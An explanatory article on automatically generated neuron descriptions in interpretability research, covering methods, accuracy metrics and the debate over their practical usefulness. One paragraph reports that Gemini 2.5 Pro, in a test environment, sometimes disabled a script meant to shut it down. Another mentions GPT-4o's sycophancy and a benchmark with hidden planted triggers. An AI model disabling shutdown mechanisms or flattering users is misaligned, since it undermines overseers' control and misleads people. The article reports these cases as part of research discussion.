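# The practical value of natural-language neuron descriptions, and how to test it

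## What is a natural-language neuron description, and how is one made?

A natural-language neuron description is a short text about one neuron in a neural network. For example, a neuron that responds to writing in photographs might be described as "words and letters". Most descriptions cover the inputs that activate the neuron, and a few cover how the neuron affects the network's output. Writing them by hand is slow, so researchers have built systems that write them automatically, in some cases for every neuron in a model. This work is part of interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It has practical appeal because someone who knows what the parts of a model respond to might be able to find the part that causes a fault and repair it. However, most papers measure how accurate the descriptions are, and far fewer measure whether people can use them.

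### Neurons, exemplars and features

A neural network consists of many small computing elements called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers and puts out a single number, its activation. In a network that sorts photographs by subject, a neuron might have an activation of 0 on a photograph of an empty beach and 8 on one of a street sign. To find out what the neuron responds to, researchers usually run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep the ones with the highest activations, called the neuron's exemplars. If these show street signs, book covers and shop fronts, "words and letters" is a reasonable description of the neuron. In a language model the input is text, which the model handles as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each neuron has an activation at every token.

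Classifiers often pick up spurious features, which are properties that correlate with the right answer in the training data but aren't a sound reason for it. Cows mostly stand on grass in photographs, so a network can learn to rely on green backgrounds and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) mentions a model that classified an apple with the word "iPod" written on it as an iPod. Suppose a researcher ablates a "words and letters" neuron in that model, which means switching it off, usually by setting its activation to zero on every input. If the model then classifies the apple correctly, the neuron contributed to the error.

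Some neurons can't be described in one short phrase because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. The best-known example, revisited in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years the leading explanation was that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it represents unrelated ones with the same neuron. Researchers responded by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Ideally, the SAE would have separate features for cat faces and car fronts.

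Like a neuron, an SAE feature has one activation per input, although it is not a native part of the model. The description methods need only these activations to rank the inputs, take the top ones and describe what they have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), therefore presents a single procedure for neurons and SAE features. The procedure has also become cheap. The research group EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with roughly $200,000 with earlier methods.

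Some researchers now doubt that SAEs were necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of its neurons have one main function, if one treats positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata acknowledges that this figure depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations. Experiments on how useful descriptions are have used both neurons and SAE features, and "unit" is the general word for anything inside a model that gets a description.

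### MILAN, step by step

Early automatic methods chose each neuron's label from a fixed list. Network Dissection, from 2017, used images whose pixels people had labelled, and gave each neuron the label that best overlapped the regions where it was active. This works for a concept like "dog", but not for a neuron that Hernandez and colleagues found in a scene classifier, which activates on grass near animals but not on grass alone. Their system, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), writes free-text descriptions instead.

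MILAN starts from exemplars. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activation of neuron *i* on an image patch *x*, the exemplar set is

*E*ᵢ = { *x* : *f*ᵢ(*x*) > *η*ᵢ }

or every patch on which the activation exceeds a threshold *η*ᵢ. That set is enormous, so in practice MILAN keeps the 15 images that activate the neuron most. The threshold sits at the 0.99 quantile of the neuron's activations, and it marks the regions within those images that count: the ones where the activation is in its top 1%.

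The team then showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk exemplar sets for about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models and asked what the marked regions had in common. Three people captioned each neuron, which gave about 60,000 captions. Existing caption collections were unsuitable because their captions describe the whole scene in a single photograph.

With these captions the team trained two models. One is an image captioner that estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person looking at the exemplars *E* would write the description *d*. The other works from the text alone and estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would write *d* for any neuron at all. MILAN picks the text with the highest value of

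log *p*(*d* | *E*) − *λ* log *p*(*d*)

This is ordinary captioning when *λ* = 0 and pointwise mutual information when *λ* = 1. Pointwise mutual information is high for a text that fits these exemplars much better than it fits neurons in general, but it penalises common words such as "the", and the results read badly. Hernandez and colleagues therefore set *λ* to 0.2. The captioner proposes 50 likely descriptions and the formula reranks them, so a description to which the captioner assigns low probability is never considered.

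Some invented numbers show how much hangs on *λ*. Take two candidates for the grass neuron, with scores in natural logarithms:

| Candidate | *p*(*d*) given *E* | *p*(*d*) for any neuron | Score with *λ* = 1 | Score with *λ* = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "animals" | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | −1.15 |
| "grass near animals" | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.91 | −1.61 |

With *λ* = 1, the specific description scores much higher, because it is 50 times as likely for this neuron as for neurons in general, while "animals" is only twice as likely. With *λ* = 0.2, the general description scores higher. The order changes at about *λ* = 0.30. The choice of *λ* therefore determines whether someone looking for neurons that respond to grassy backgrounds would find this one by searching for "grass". MILAN has produced both specific descriptions, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects", and general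 ones, such as "similar color patterns" for a neuron that a human annotator had captioned "sea life".

### Later methods

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids the human captions that MILAN needs by using CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into comparable vectors. The method starts with a set of images and a list of concepts, by default the 20,000 most common English words. It uses CLIP to score how well each concept fits each image, and records the neuron's average activation on each image. It then labels the neuron with the concept whose scores across the images best match the neuron's activations. Cosine similarity measures this match poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the neuron, so Oikarinen and Weng use a formula closely related to MILAN's. The method is fast, labeling all the neurons in five layers of ResNet-50,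 a standard image classifier, in four minutes. But it can only choose labels from the list, so with a list of single words it could return "grass" or "animals" but not "grass near animals", unless the user added that phrase.

For language models, the exemplars are pieces of text, which another language model can read. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* to explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through the model, took the 20 that activated a neuron most, and gave them to GPT-4 with the activation beside each token. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. A "simulator", also GPT-4, then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a text. The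 accuracy score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, and most scores were low.

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved on this mainly by generating many candidate descriptions and keeping the best. At the research lab Transluce, they described the 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A neuron's activation can be negative or positive, so each neuron got two descriptions, one for each sign. One neuron, for example, has strongly negative activations on places in the Pacific Northwest and strongly positive ones on mentions of the east. For each description, an explainer model wrote 25 candidates from 10 to 20 exemplars, and a small simulator scored them. Candidates for the same neuron can score very differently. In one case, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while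 a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. Describing the whole model cost about $21,000, or about $0.046 per neuron.

A system that only reads exemplars cannot test its descriptions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, a vision-language model that runs experiments by writing small programs. It often starts with the 15 images that activate a neuron most, forms a hypothesis, and then generates or edits images to test it, for instance by putting a bow tie on a pet and then on a child. To evaluate MAIA, the team built artificial neurons with known behaviour, including conditional ones, such as a neuron that responds to a dog only when there is a leash in the picture. That neuron's exemplars all show dogs with leashes, so a reader could easily describe it as responding to dogs. An image of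 a dog without a leash would reveal the mistake, because the neuron would not respond. MAIA still needed a human to steer it away from confirmation bias and from conclusions based on a handful of images.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues later used agents to describe neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger language model. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. A more impressive result is that new text written using the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

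Most of these methods focus on a neuron's strongest activations and its inputs, so their descriptions can miss what the neuron does at weaker activations and how it affects the output. Choi and colleagues note that the neurons with the most influence on a particular answer sometimes have activations well below the range of their exemplars, where the description may not hold. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) shows a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated settings, when the prompt is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The Transluce description of that neuron does not mention John, so anyone searching the descriptions for the source of a stray "John" in the model's answers would miss the neuron.

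### What a user can do with a list of descriptions

Researchers can search a finished list of descriptions to find relevant neurons. Hernandez and colleagues searched MILAN's descriptions for "text", "word" and "letter" to choose neurons to remove from a classifier, and for words like "face" and "nose" to audit models trained on photographs with blurred faces. Instead of keywords, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used an AI agent or a similarity search to choose neurons for tasks such as detecting harmful text. Their selection also drew on the exemplar passages and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output, so the chosen neurons' performance can't be credited to the descriptions alone.

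A user can also count descriptions of a given kind and ablate, or switch off, the neurons they belong to. Hernandez and colleagues described every neuron in ResNet18, a small image classifier, ranked the neurons by the wording of their descriptions, and ablated them 2% at a time while measuring accuracy. Accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than when they ablated neurons at random. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different words, as in "dog faces and cupcakes". They took this to mean that neurons for attributes and relations matter more to the classifier. That may be right, but neurons with many adjectives in their descriptions are most common in early layers and those with mixed descriptions in late layers, so part of the effect may come from the neurons' position in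 the network. A program sorted the descriptions, so nobody had to read them for the experiment.

The wording of a description matters most when a person reads it. Someone who wants to know why a model gave an odd answer can look up the neurons that contributed to it and read their descriptions for clues. Choi and colleagues made their database for an interface that supports this and also lets users group neurons with related descriptions and change their activations together. A keyword search can succeed with a clumsy description if it contains the right word, but a person who reads a vague or mistaken description may spend hours on the wrong neuron.

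## Why do critics call this work weakly motivated?

Papers on neuron descriptions usually open with a practical reason for the work. Bai and Iyer (2024), for example, introduce their method, Describe-and-Dissect, by noting that people can't place appropriate trust in networks they don't understand, and that wider adoption will require more insight into how networks work. But most of the experiments in such papers measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether people would trust the network more after reading the descriptions, or whether they should.

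The complaint about weak motivation concerns this gap. It combines four claims, and each calls for different evidence. The classifier that mistook an apple with "iPod" written on it for an iPod can illustrate all of them:

- Nobody has shown a use. Researchers report that "words and letters" predicts a neuron's activations well, and they stop there. To answer this claim, they would have to try the descriptions on a downstream task, which is a practical job with a measurable result, such as making the classifier more robust.
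- The use doesn't depend on the descriptions. Suppose a team ablates every neuron described as responding to text, and the classifier improves. The team might have found the same neurons by comparing activations on photographs with and without writing. The relevant evidence is a comparison with neurons that someone chose without reading any descriptions.
- A simpler method does the job better. Retraining the classifier on photographs with misleading writing might fix more errors for less effort. To find out, someone has to try both.
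- The use doesn't separate good descriptions from bad ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to white letters on dark signs. One method describes it as "text" and another as "white letters on dark signs". A search for "text" or "letters" finds the neuron either way, and the classifier improves by the same amount. The relevant evidence is whether the result changes when the descriptions get better or worse.

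Whether a method needs neuron descriptions is a separate question from whether it works better than the alternatives. For example, descriptions might be indispensable for finding the right neurons in a repair that still works less well than retraining.

### What researchers measure

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation for explanations of a model. The most demanding is application-grounded evaluation, in which real users do a real task. If the explanations are for doctors, doctors use them to diagnose patients, and the researchers measure whether the diagnoses improve. An important baseline is how well people do with human-written explanations.

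Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but the task is simpler and lay volunteers can do it. They might choose the better of two explanations, or read an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead compute a formal measure as a proxy for an explanation's quality. This costs less than experiments with people, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly when such experiments have already validated the kind of model or measure being used. They also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments with people would be unethical.

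Most evaluations of neuron descriptions are functionally grounded. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect on neurons in a classifier's last layer, where the correct labels are known. Hernandez and colleagues scored MILAN's descriptions by their similarity to human captions. Bills and colleagues' accuracy score resembles the human-grounded task of predicting a model's output from an explanation, except that GPT-4 makes the predictions. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* also uses simulated activations. Huang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that most automated metrics apply to individual neurons and that only a few measure the model's behaviour after ablation or editing.

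Some teams have carried out human-grounded evaluations. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai et al., 2025), people chose Describe-and-Dissect's description of a neuron more than twice as often as the best competitor's. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen and colleagues (2026) used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to compare methods, and warn that these workers aren't experts and often make labelling errors. These tests provide evidence about which descriptions fit best, but they don't involve a job that the descriptions could help someone do. Bai and colleagues do add a case study on models that predict land cover.

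MILAN's ablation experiments don't fit neatly into any of the three levels. Making a classifier more robust is a practical task, but Hernandez and colleagues chose the neurons with a keyword search and recruited no users. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain something to a human, so their most realistic tests need human participants. Programs and AI agents can now act on descriptions too, as in Shone and Dunlap's work. When they do, a more robust classifier is direct evidence that the descriptions are useful, even if no people took part, but it doesn't show that a person could have used them to do the same.

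### What would count as a use

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that interpretability research mainly lacks criteria for practical success, not methods. They call such research actionable if its insights about a model guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they count only decisions that people would not have made otherwise. A repair based on neuron descriptions therefore does not count if the team would have ablated the same neurons without the descriptions.

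Their definition has two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely researchers specify the action, and validation is how much evidence they have that it helps. A suggestion that descriptions "could inform safety research" is low on both. "Ablate every neuron whose description mentions text" is concrete, and researchers can validate it by doing it and measuring the classifier's errors.

Orgad and colleagues also offer a checklist. Researchers should define a specific problem, identify who will act on the findings, propose an action and try it out, preferably on large models and realistic data. They should then check whether the result

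- beats standard methods such as prompting or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples);
- holds up in other models and settings;
- leaves the model's other abilities intact;
- gives the intended audience explanations they can use.

This covers three of the four claims fairly well, but it doesn't compare good descriptions with bad ones. A team could satisfy the whole checklist with a keyword search for "text" and still not learn which description method to prefer.

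Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. The figure covers interpretability in general, not just neuron descriptions, and it is hard to say what it implies about the wider field. The true share could be higher, because people who submit to a workshop with that name probably try harder than most to show a use. It could also be lower, because the workshop's reviewers were presumably looking for this fault and a single complaint was enough for a paper to count.

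Incentives may be part of the explanation. Orgad and colleagues point out that researchers can publish a new method without demonstrating an application, while reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". The public reviews of *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) are consistent with this. Mu and Andreas extended Network Dissection by labelling neurons with logical combinations of concepts, such as "water, but not blue". They presented these explanations as an accessible way for end users to fool a model by copying part of one image into another.

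One reviewer listed the lack of experiments with end users as a weakness. Another complained that one section had "tantalizing examples" but no large-scale measurements, and asked for more concrete results. Neither reviewer objected to the motivation, and the second called the question extremely important. The meta-review described the reviewers as "quite positive" and listed the need for labelled data and the choice of tasks as points to clarify, but did not mention end users. This is only one paper, but its reviewers supported publication even though they noticed that the evidence of use was missing.

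### Why simpler tools are the main competitor

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made a broader critique in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). He argued that interpretability tools should be judged by the same standard as every other way of finding and fixing faults, with no extra credit for being difficult or intellectually interesting.

Casper illustrates the standard with a neuron that seems to detect dogs. A researcher who sees dogs in a visualization of the neuron has a hypothesis. Showing that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things is better, but the neuron could still be doing something more complicated that correlates with dogs. Casper is satisfied when the researcher ablates the neuron and the network can no longer classify dogs, even in unfamiliar kinds of images, but does everything else as well as before. An accuracy score is evidence of the second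 kind, because it doesn't show whether anyone can use the description to change the model's behaviour predictably.

To get a rough sense of the field, Casper examined all four papers with "interpretability" in the title at NeurIPS 2021, another major conference. In Casper's judgement, none of them connected its method to anything of practical value. Four is a very small sample, and none of the papers was about neuron descriptions.

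Casper and colleagues also built a benchmark that does separate better tools from worse ones. They planted 12 hidden triggers in a network and tested nine tools that generate images to reveal what a network responds to. People then tried to identify each trigger from the images in a multiple-choice test. Some tools helped little, and even with the better ones, people chose correctly less than half the time on average. These tools don't produce descriptions, but the same kind of task could show whether one description method is more useful than another.

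In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that, for similar reasons, it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, after disappointing progress by itself and others. It now favours "pragmatic interpretability", which starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI. The researchers choose a proxy task, an objective test on current models that tracks progress on that problem, and try the simplest methods first. These include prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs). In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads the team, cited a case in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

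In one of its own investigations, the team explained a model's behaviour with simple methods, without needing to look at any neurons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test environment, and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The team read the model's reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

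The team's experience with SAEs is closer to the case of neuron descriptions. During 2024 it judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reproduced a model's activations with a given number of active features. Some designs improved this measure, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do. It learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's activations) would handle unfamiliar data better if it used a few SAE features, but this was mostly false. The team concluded that SAEs are useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that researchers who already know what they want to study are better off building a dataset of examples.

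A higher accuracy score doesn't by itself show that descriptions are more useful. If a new method raises the average score from 0.4 to 0.5, someone still has to find out what users can do with the new descriptions that they couldn't do with the old ones.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's paper suggests why simpler tools so often work better when the target is clear. They argue that many systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, and that people need explanations when they can't fully specify what they want from a system or list all the ways it could fail. An engineer who already knows that writing misleads a classifier can specify the problem, build a test for it and train against it. Descriptions are more likely to help when nobody knows what the fault is, because someone reading them might notice something unexpected.

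Fair experiments are difficult because researchers need a known fault to score the results, but simpler tools have the advantage when the fault is known. One way around this is to plant a fault and keep it secret from the people looking for it, as Casper and colleagues did with their triggers.

Even people who defend interpretability accept part of the criticism. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) argues that the field has already led to better models but has no success story in AI safety yet. Potts gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic. People detected the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals contributed. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues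 (2025), who include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also accept that many of the practical benefits depend on unsolved problems.

### How researchers defend the work

Some researchers who develop description methods agree with the critics that descriptions should be judged by their usefulness. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues called their accuracy results a "sanity check" and warned against treating them as direct evidence that their method, MILAN, was useful. They wrote that the final test is whether such a tool gives human users actionable insights. They then tried to show that the descriptions were useful by applying them to an ablation study, an audit and the removal of text neurons. But the users in all three cases were the researchers themselves, who had built the method and picked the tasks.

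Other researchers reject the demand for immediate usefulness. David Bau, who worked on both Network Dissection and MILAN, responded to the pragmatic turn with *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), an essay about Venetian glassmaking. Orgad and colleagues summarise it as arguing for curiosity-driven research because nobody can yet predict which techniques will lead to actionable insights. Richard Ngo similarly argued in a comment on the DeepMind post that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Leo Gao adds in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

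Potts points out that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption, and that many researchers once mocked neural networks as a dead end. These examples are a good reason not to dismiss a whole field. They are weaker evidence about the prospects of any particular method, because they leave out the neglected fields that never became useful.

The critics accept much of the case for exploratory work. Orgad and colleagues call such work "imperative" for the field. The DeepMind team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. The team expects that too many will choose exploratory work because they enjoy it, and recommends a time limit. Its own target is two weeks, after which a researcher should look for a task where the new insight makes a difference.

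How neuron descriptions should be judged depends largely on what the researchers say they are trying to achieve. Doshi-Velez and Kim hold that an evaluation should match the claimed contribution. Accurate descriptions are enough if a team wants to know what neurons respond to. But a team that justifies the work by appealing to trust or safety has claimed a practical benefit, and the chance of some future discovery isn't evidence of that benefit. It was also more reasonable to wait for practical benefits when the methods were new. Describing every neuron in a language model now takes few resources, so researchers can test the descriptions on real tasks much more easily.

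Another defence is that descriptions are infrastructure whose value will show up in tools that other people build, so a new description method shouldn't have to come with a finished application. Choi and colleagues, for example, publicly released both their database and the model that wrote the descriptions. The DeepMind team also welcomes infrastructure and datasets that speed up later work on practical tasks, once researchers have identified what is holding that work back.

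This is a reasonable defence of a large public database, since one team produces the descriptions and many others can try them out. But it only postpones the question of whether the descriptions are useful. Even a successful debugging tool built on the database might not answer it. The tool might also show each neuron's exemplars and its activations on the current input, and a user who never read the descriptions might find the fault just as quickly.

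## Does a more accurate description make a more useful one?

A description can predict a neuron's activations perfectly without mentioning what a user needs to know. Researchers usually compare description methods by their accuracy scores, though different scores catch different mistakes. They expect the most accurate descriptions to be the most useful, which is plausible because a wrong description will send people to the wrong neuron.

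### How researchers score accuracy

Some scores depend on human judgement. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human-written captions, and other teams have shown people a neuron's exemplars and asked whether a description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that asking about exemplars measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that fit the description. A description that is much too broad can therefore have perfect recall.

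Take a neuron that responds to dogs only when they are on a leash. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a collection of 1,000 images includes 100 dogs, 20 of them on leashes. The description "dogs on leashes" would get a perfect score on every common measure, but the scores for "dogs" vary widely:

| Measure | What it measures | Score for "dogs" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Share of activating images that fit the description | 1.00 |
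| Precision | Share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron | 0.20 |
| Intersection over union | Images that do both, as a share of images that do either | 0.20 |
| Correlation | Match between the description's predictions and the activations, over all images | 0.43 |
| Detection | Accuracy at telling activating images from an equal number of random others | 0.96 |

Recall doesn't count the 80 dogs without leashes. In a detection test, a judge model reads the description and decides which inputs activate the neuron. The judge makes few mistakes when the non-activating images are random, because few of them contain a dog. If they all showed dogs without leashes, the judge would do no better than guessing.

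Network Dissection used intersection over union, applied to regions of images. Bills and colleagues used correlation, with GPT-4 simulating the activations from the description. If *a*ᵢ is the neuron's activation on input *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the prediction (for example, 1 if the input fits the description and 0 if it doesn't), the correlation is

*ρ* = the average over all inputs of [(*a*ᵢ − *μ*(*a*)) / *σ*(*a*)] × [(*c*ᵢ − *μ*(*c*)) / *σ*(*c*)]

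where *μ* is the mean and *σ* the standard deviation. A description gets a high score if it fits the inputs with high activations and doesn't fit the others.

Correlation over a whole dataset catches both kinds of mistake, but it is expensive to measure with people because they have to check the description against every image. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, an early version of *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) put the cost of evaluating one description at about $600, with three workers per image. The workers also had an error rate of about 13%, so if only 10 images in 10,000 contained a lizard, a worker would wrongly report a lizard in about 1,300 of the others.

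Oikarinen and colleagues therefore showed workers mainly the images likely to affect the correlation most, such as those that activated the neuron strongly and probably contained the concept. They then corrected for this uneven sampling and combined the workers' answers using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how rare most concepts are. Together, these changes cut the estimated cost of their whole comparison from $108,000 to $720.

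### How GPT-4's descriptions did on stricter tests

The best-known evidence that a high accuracy score can mislead comes from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), in which Huang and colleagues examined GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%.

In their observational test, they checked whether a description was too broad by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. They checked whether it was too narrow by searching a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and having GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the description. On average, the neurons failed to respond to about a third of the words that fitted their descriptions (a precision of 0.64), and half of the words they did respond to didn't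 fit (a recall of 0.50). One neuron described as responding to days of the week missed a "Thursday" and responded to "Philadelphia".

Among these 300 neurons, higher scores from GPT-4 weren't associated with better results. The correlation between the score and F1, which combines precision and recall, was −0.1. All the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation. Still, the score didn't help in choosing the best of the top descriptions.

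Huang and colleagues explain the discrepancy with an example. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". GPT-4's score came from ten texts, five that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The mistake can show up only if one of the random texts mentions 2001. If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. The observational test would catch the mistake because half of its sentences for that description would contain "2001".

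A description can be accurate about a neuron's inputs even if the model makes little use of the neuron. To test for this, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. For instance, a model should complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the researchers replace some neurons' activations with those from a prompt that mentions 2000, and the model answers 2001, those neurons carry the information about the year. The actual tasks included converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals.

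The team picked neurons for each task in three ways: by GPT-4's descriptions and their scores, at random, and by how strongly the neurons' activations correlated with the relevant words. The descriptions did about as well as random choice, except on numbers, where they did somewhat better. Choosing by correlation did far better on every task. Someone who wanted to edit how GPT-2 XL handles verb tense would therefore have gained almost nothing from GPT-4's descriptions and done much better with a list of verbs and the neurons' activations.

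Vague wording was another obstacle. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A user would have to guess, and so would anyone scoring the description.

These were early descriptions of an old model. The observational test was also strict, because it counted any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had written the descriptions mostly from strong ones. A description that fails on weak activations may still be useful if those activations hardly affect what the model does.

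### How accurate descriptions are now

The Goodfire study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B suggests that weak activations matter little in that model. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's expert layers each time it processed text, its loss (how badly it predicts the next token) rose by only 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their range. Descriptions based on exemplars cover these strong activations best.

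Using their descriptions, a judge distinguished activating passages from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron, which makes the model's predictions worse, and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that they estimated could be undone. To achieve this, the simulated activations have to be roughly right token by token.

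This is a big improvement on GPT-4's early descriptions, and it connects accuracy to the model's behaviour. But the simulation only has to get the activations right, because the neuron's own output weights determine how those activations affect the rest of the model. A description could therefore do well on this test without mentioning the neuron's effect.

It is also unclear how far the result about weak activations extends to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In every family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from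 37.9% to 21.5%.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and to one shared expert that is always active. Goodfire removed weak activations only from the chosen experts. When inneratom-ai also counted the shared expert, the fraction of active neurons that Goodfire had kept rose from about 8% to about 18%.

The reply is about how many neurons matter, not how well anyone can describe them, so it doesn't contradict the 95% or 73% figures. But nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to account for one token, so a user would need some way to rank the neurons first.

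A high score can also result from how researchers built the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for rules that could score well without using the descriptions. One test was fuzzing, in which a judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the description. Chen examined stored results for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. By Chen's reconstruction, the software had marked an average of 3.6 tokens in non-activating texts and 1.9 in activating ones.

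A rule that only counted the marks and compared the count with the number expected in non-activating texts achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating texts) of 0.969. Language models that read the descriptions achieved 0.838. On 500 other features, a rule that didn't use an expected number still achieved 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

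Chen found a similar weakness in OpenAI's data for GPT-2 XL, where each neuron's file lists the five most activating texts first. Predicting high activation for every token in those five texts, and none elsewhere, gave an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's simulations, based on the descriptions, averaged 0.160. GPT-4 couldn't have used this shortcut, because it didn't see the order of the texts. But knowing which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which words in them do so, was enough to beat its average score.

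These shortcuts don't show that published comparisons between methods are wrong. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing test with matching numbers of marks, the accuracy of one judge, a Llama model, changed by only 0.001, so it apparently hadn't relied on the number of marks. Shuffling the descriptions tests more directly whether a model uses them. On newly prepared texts, one commercial model's simulations had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used the right descriptions, and 0.013 when it used shuffled ones. A score of 0.84 means little if a rule that doesn't use the descriptions can score higher, but a difference between two methods on the same test may still be informative.

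### Do the more accurate methods do better on a task?

For the published version of their crowdsourced comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether their accuracy scores matched performance on a downstream task. The scores came from 100 random neurons in each of two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Four of the methods they compared went on to the task:

- CLIP-Dissect picks the best-matching concept from a list.
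- Describe-and-Dissect has language models write a description from the exemplars.
- INVERT labels a neuron with classes from a labelled dataset.
- Linear Explanations describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

For the accuracy scores, the team limited INVERT and Linear Explanations to one concept per neuron, to make the comparison fairer.

The task, which Bai and colleagues had introduced, was to find neurons in ResNet-50 that could recognize classes from datasets it wasn't trained on. For a class such as "kitchen", the team searched one layer for the neuron whose description was closest in meaning to the class name, then used that neuron's activation as a classifier. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a random image of the class activates the neuron more than a random image of something else. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

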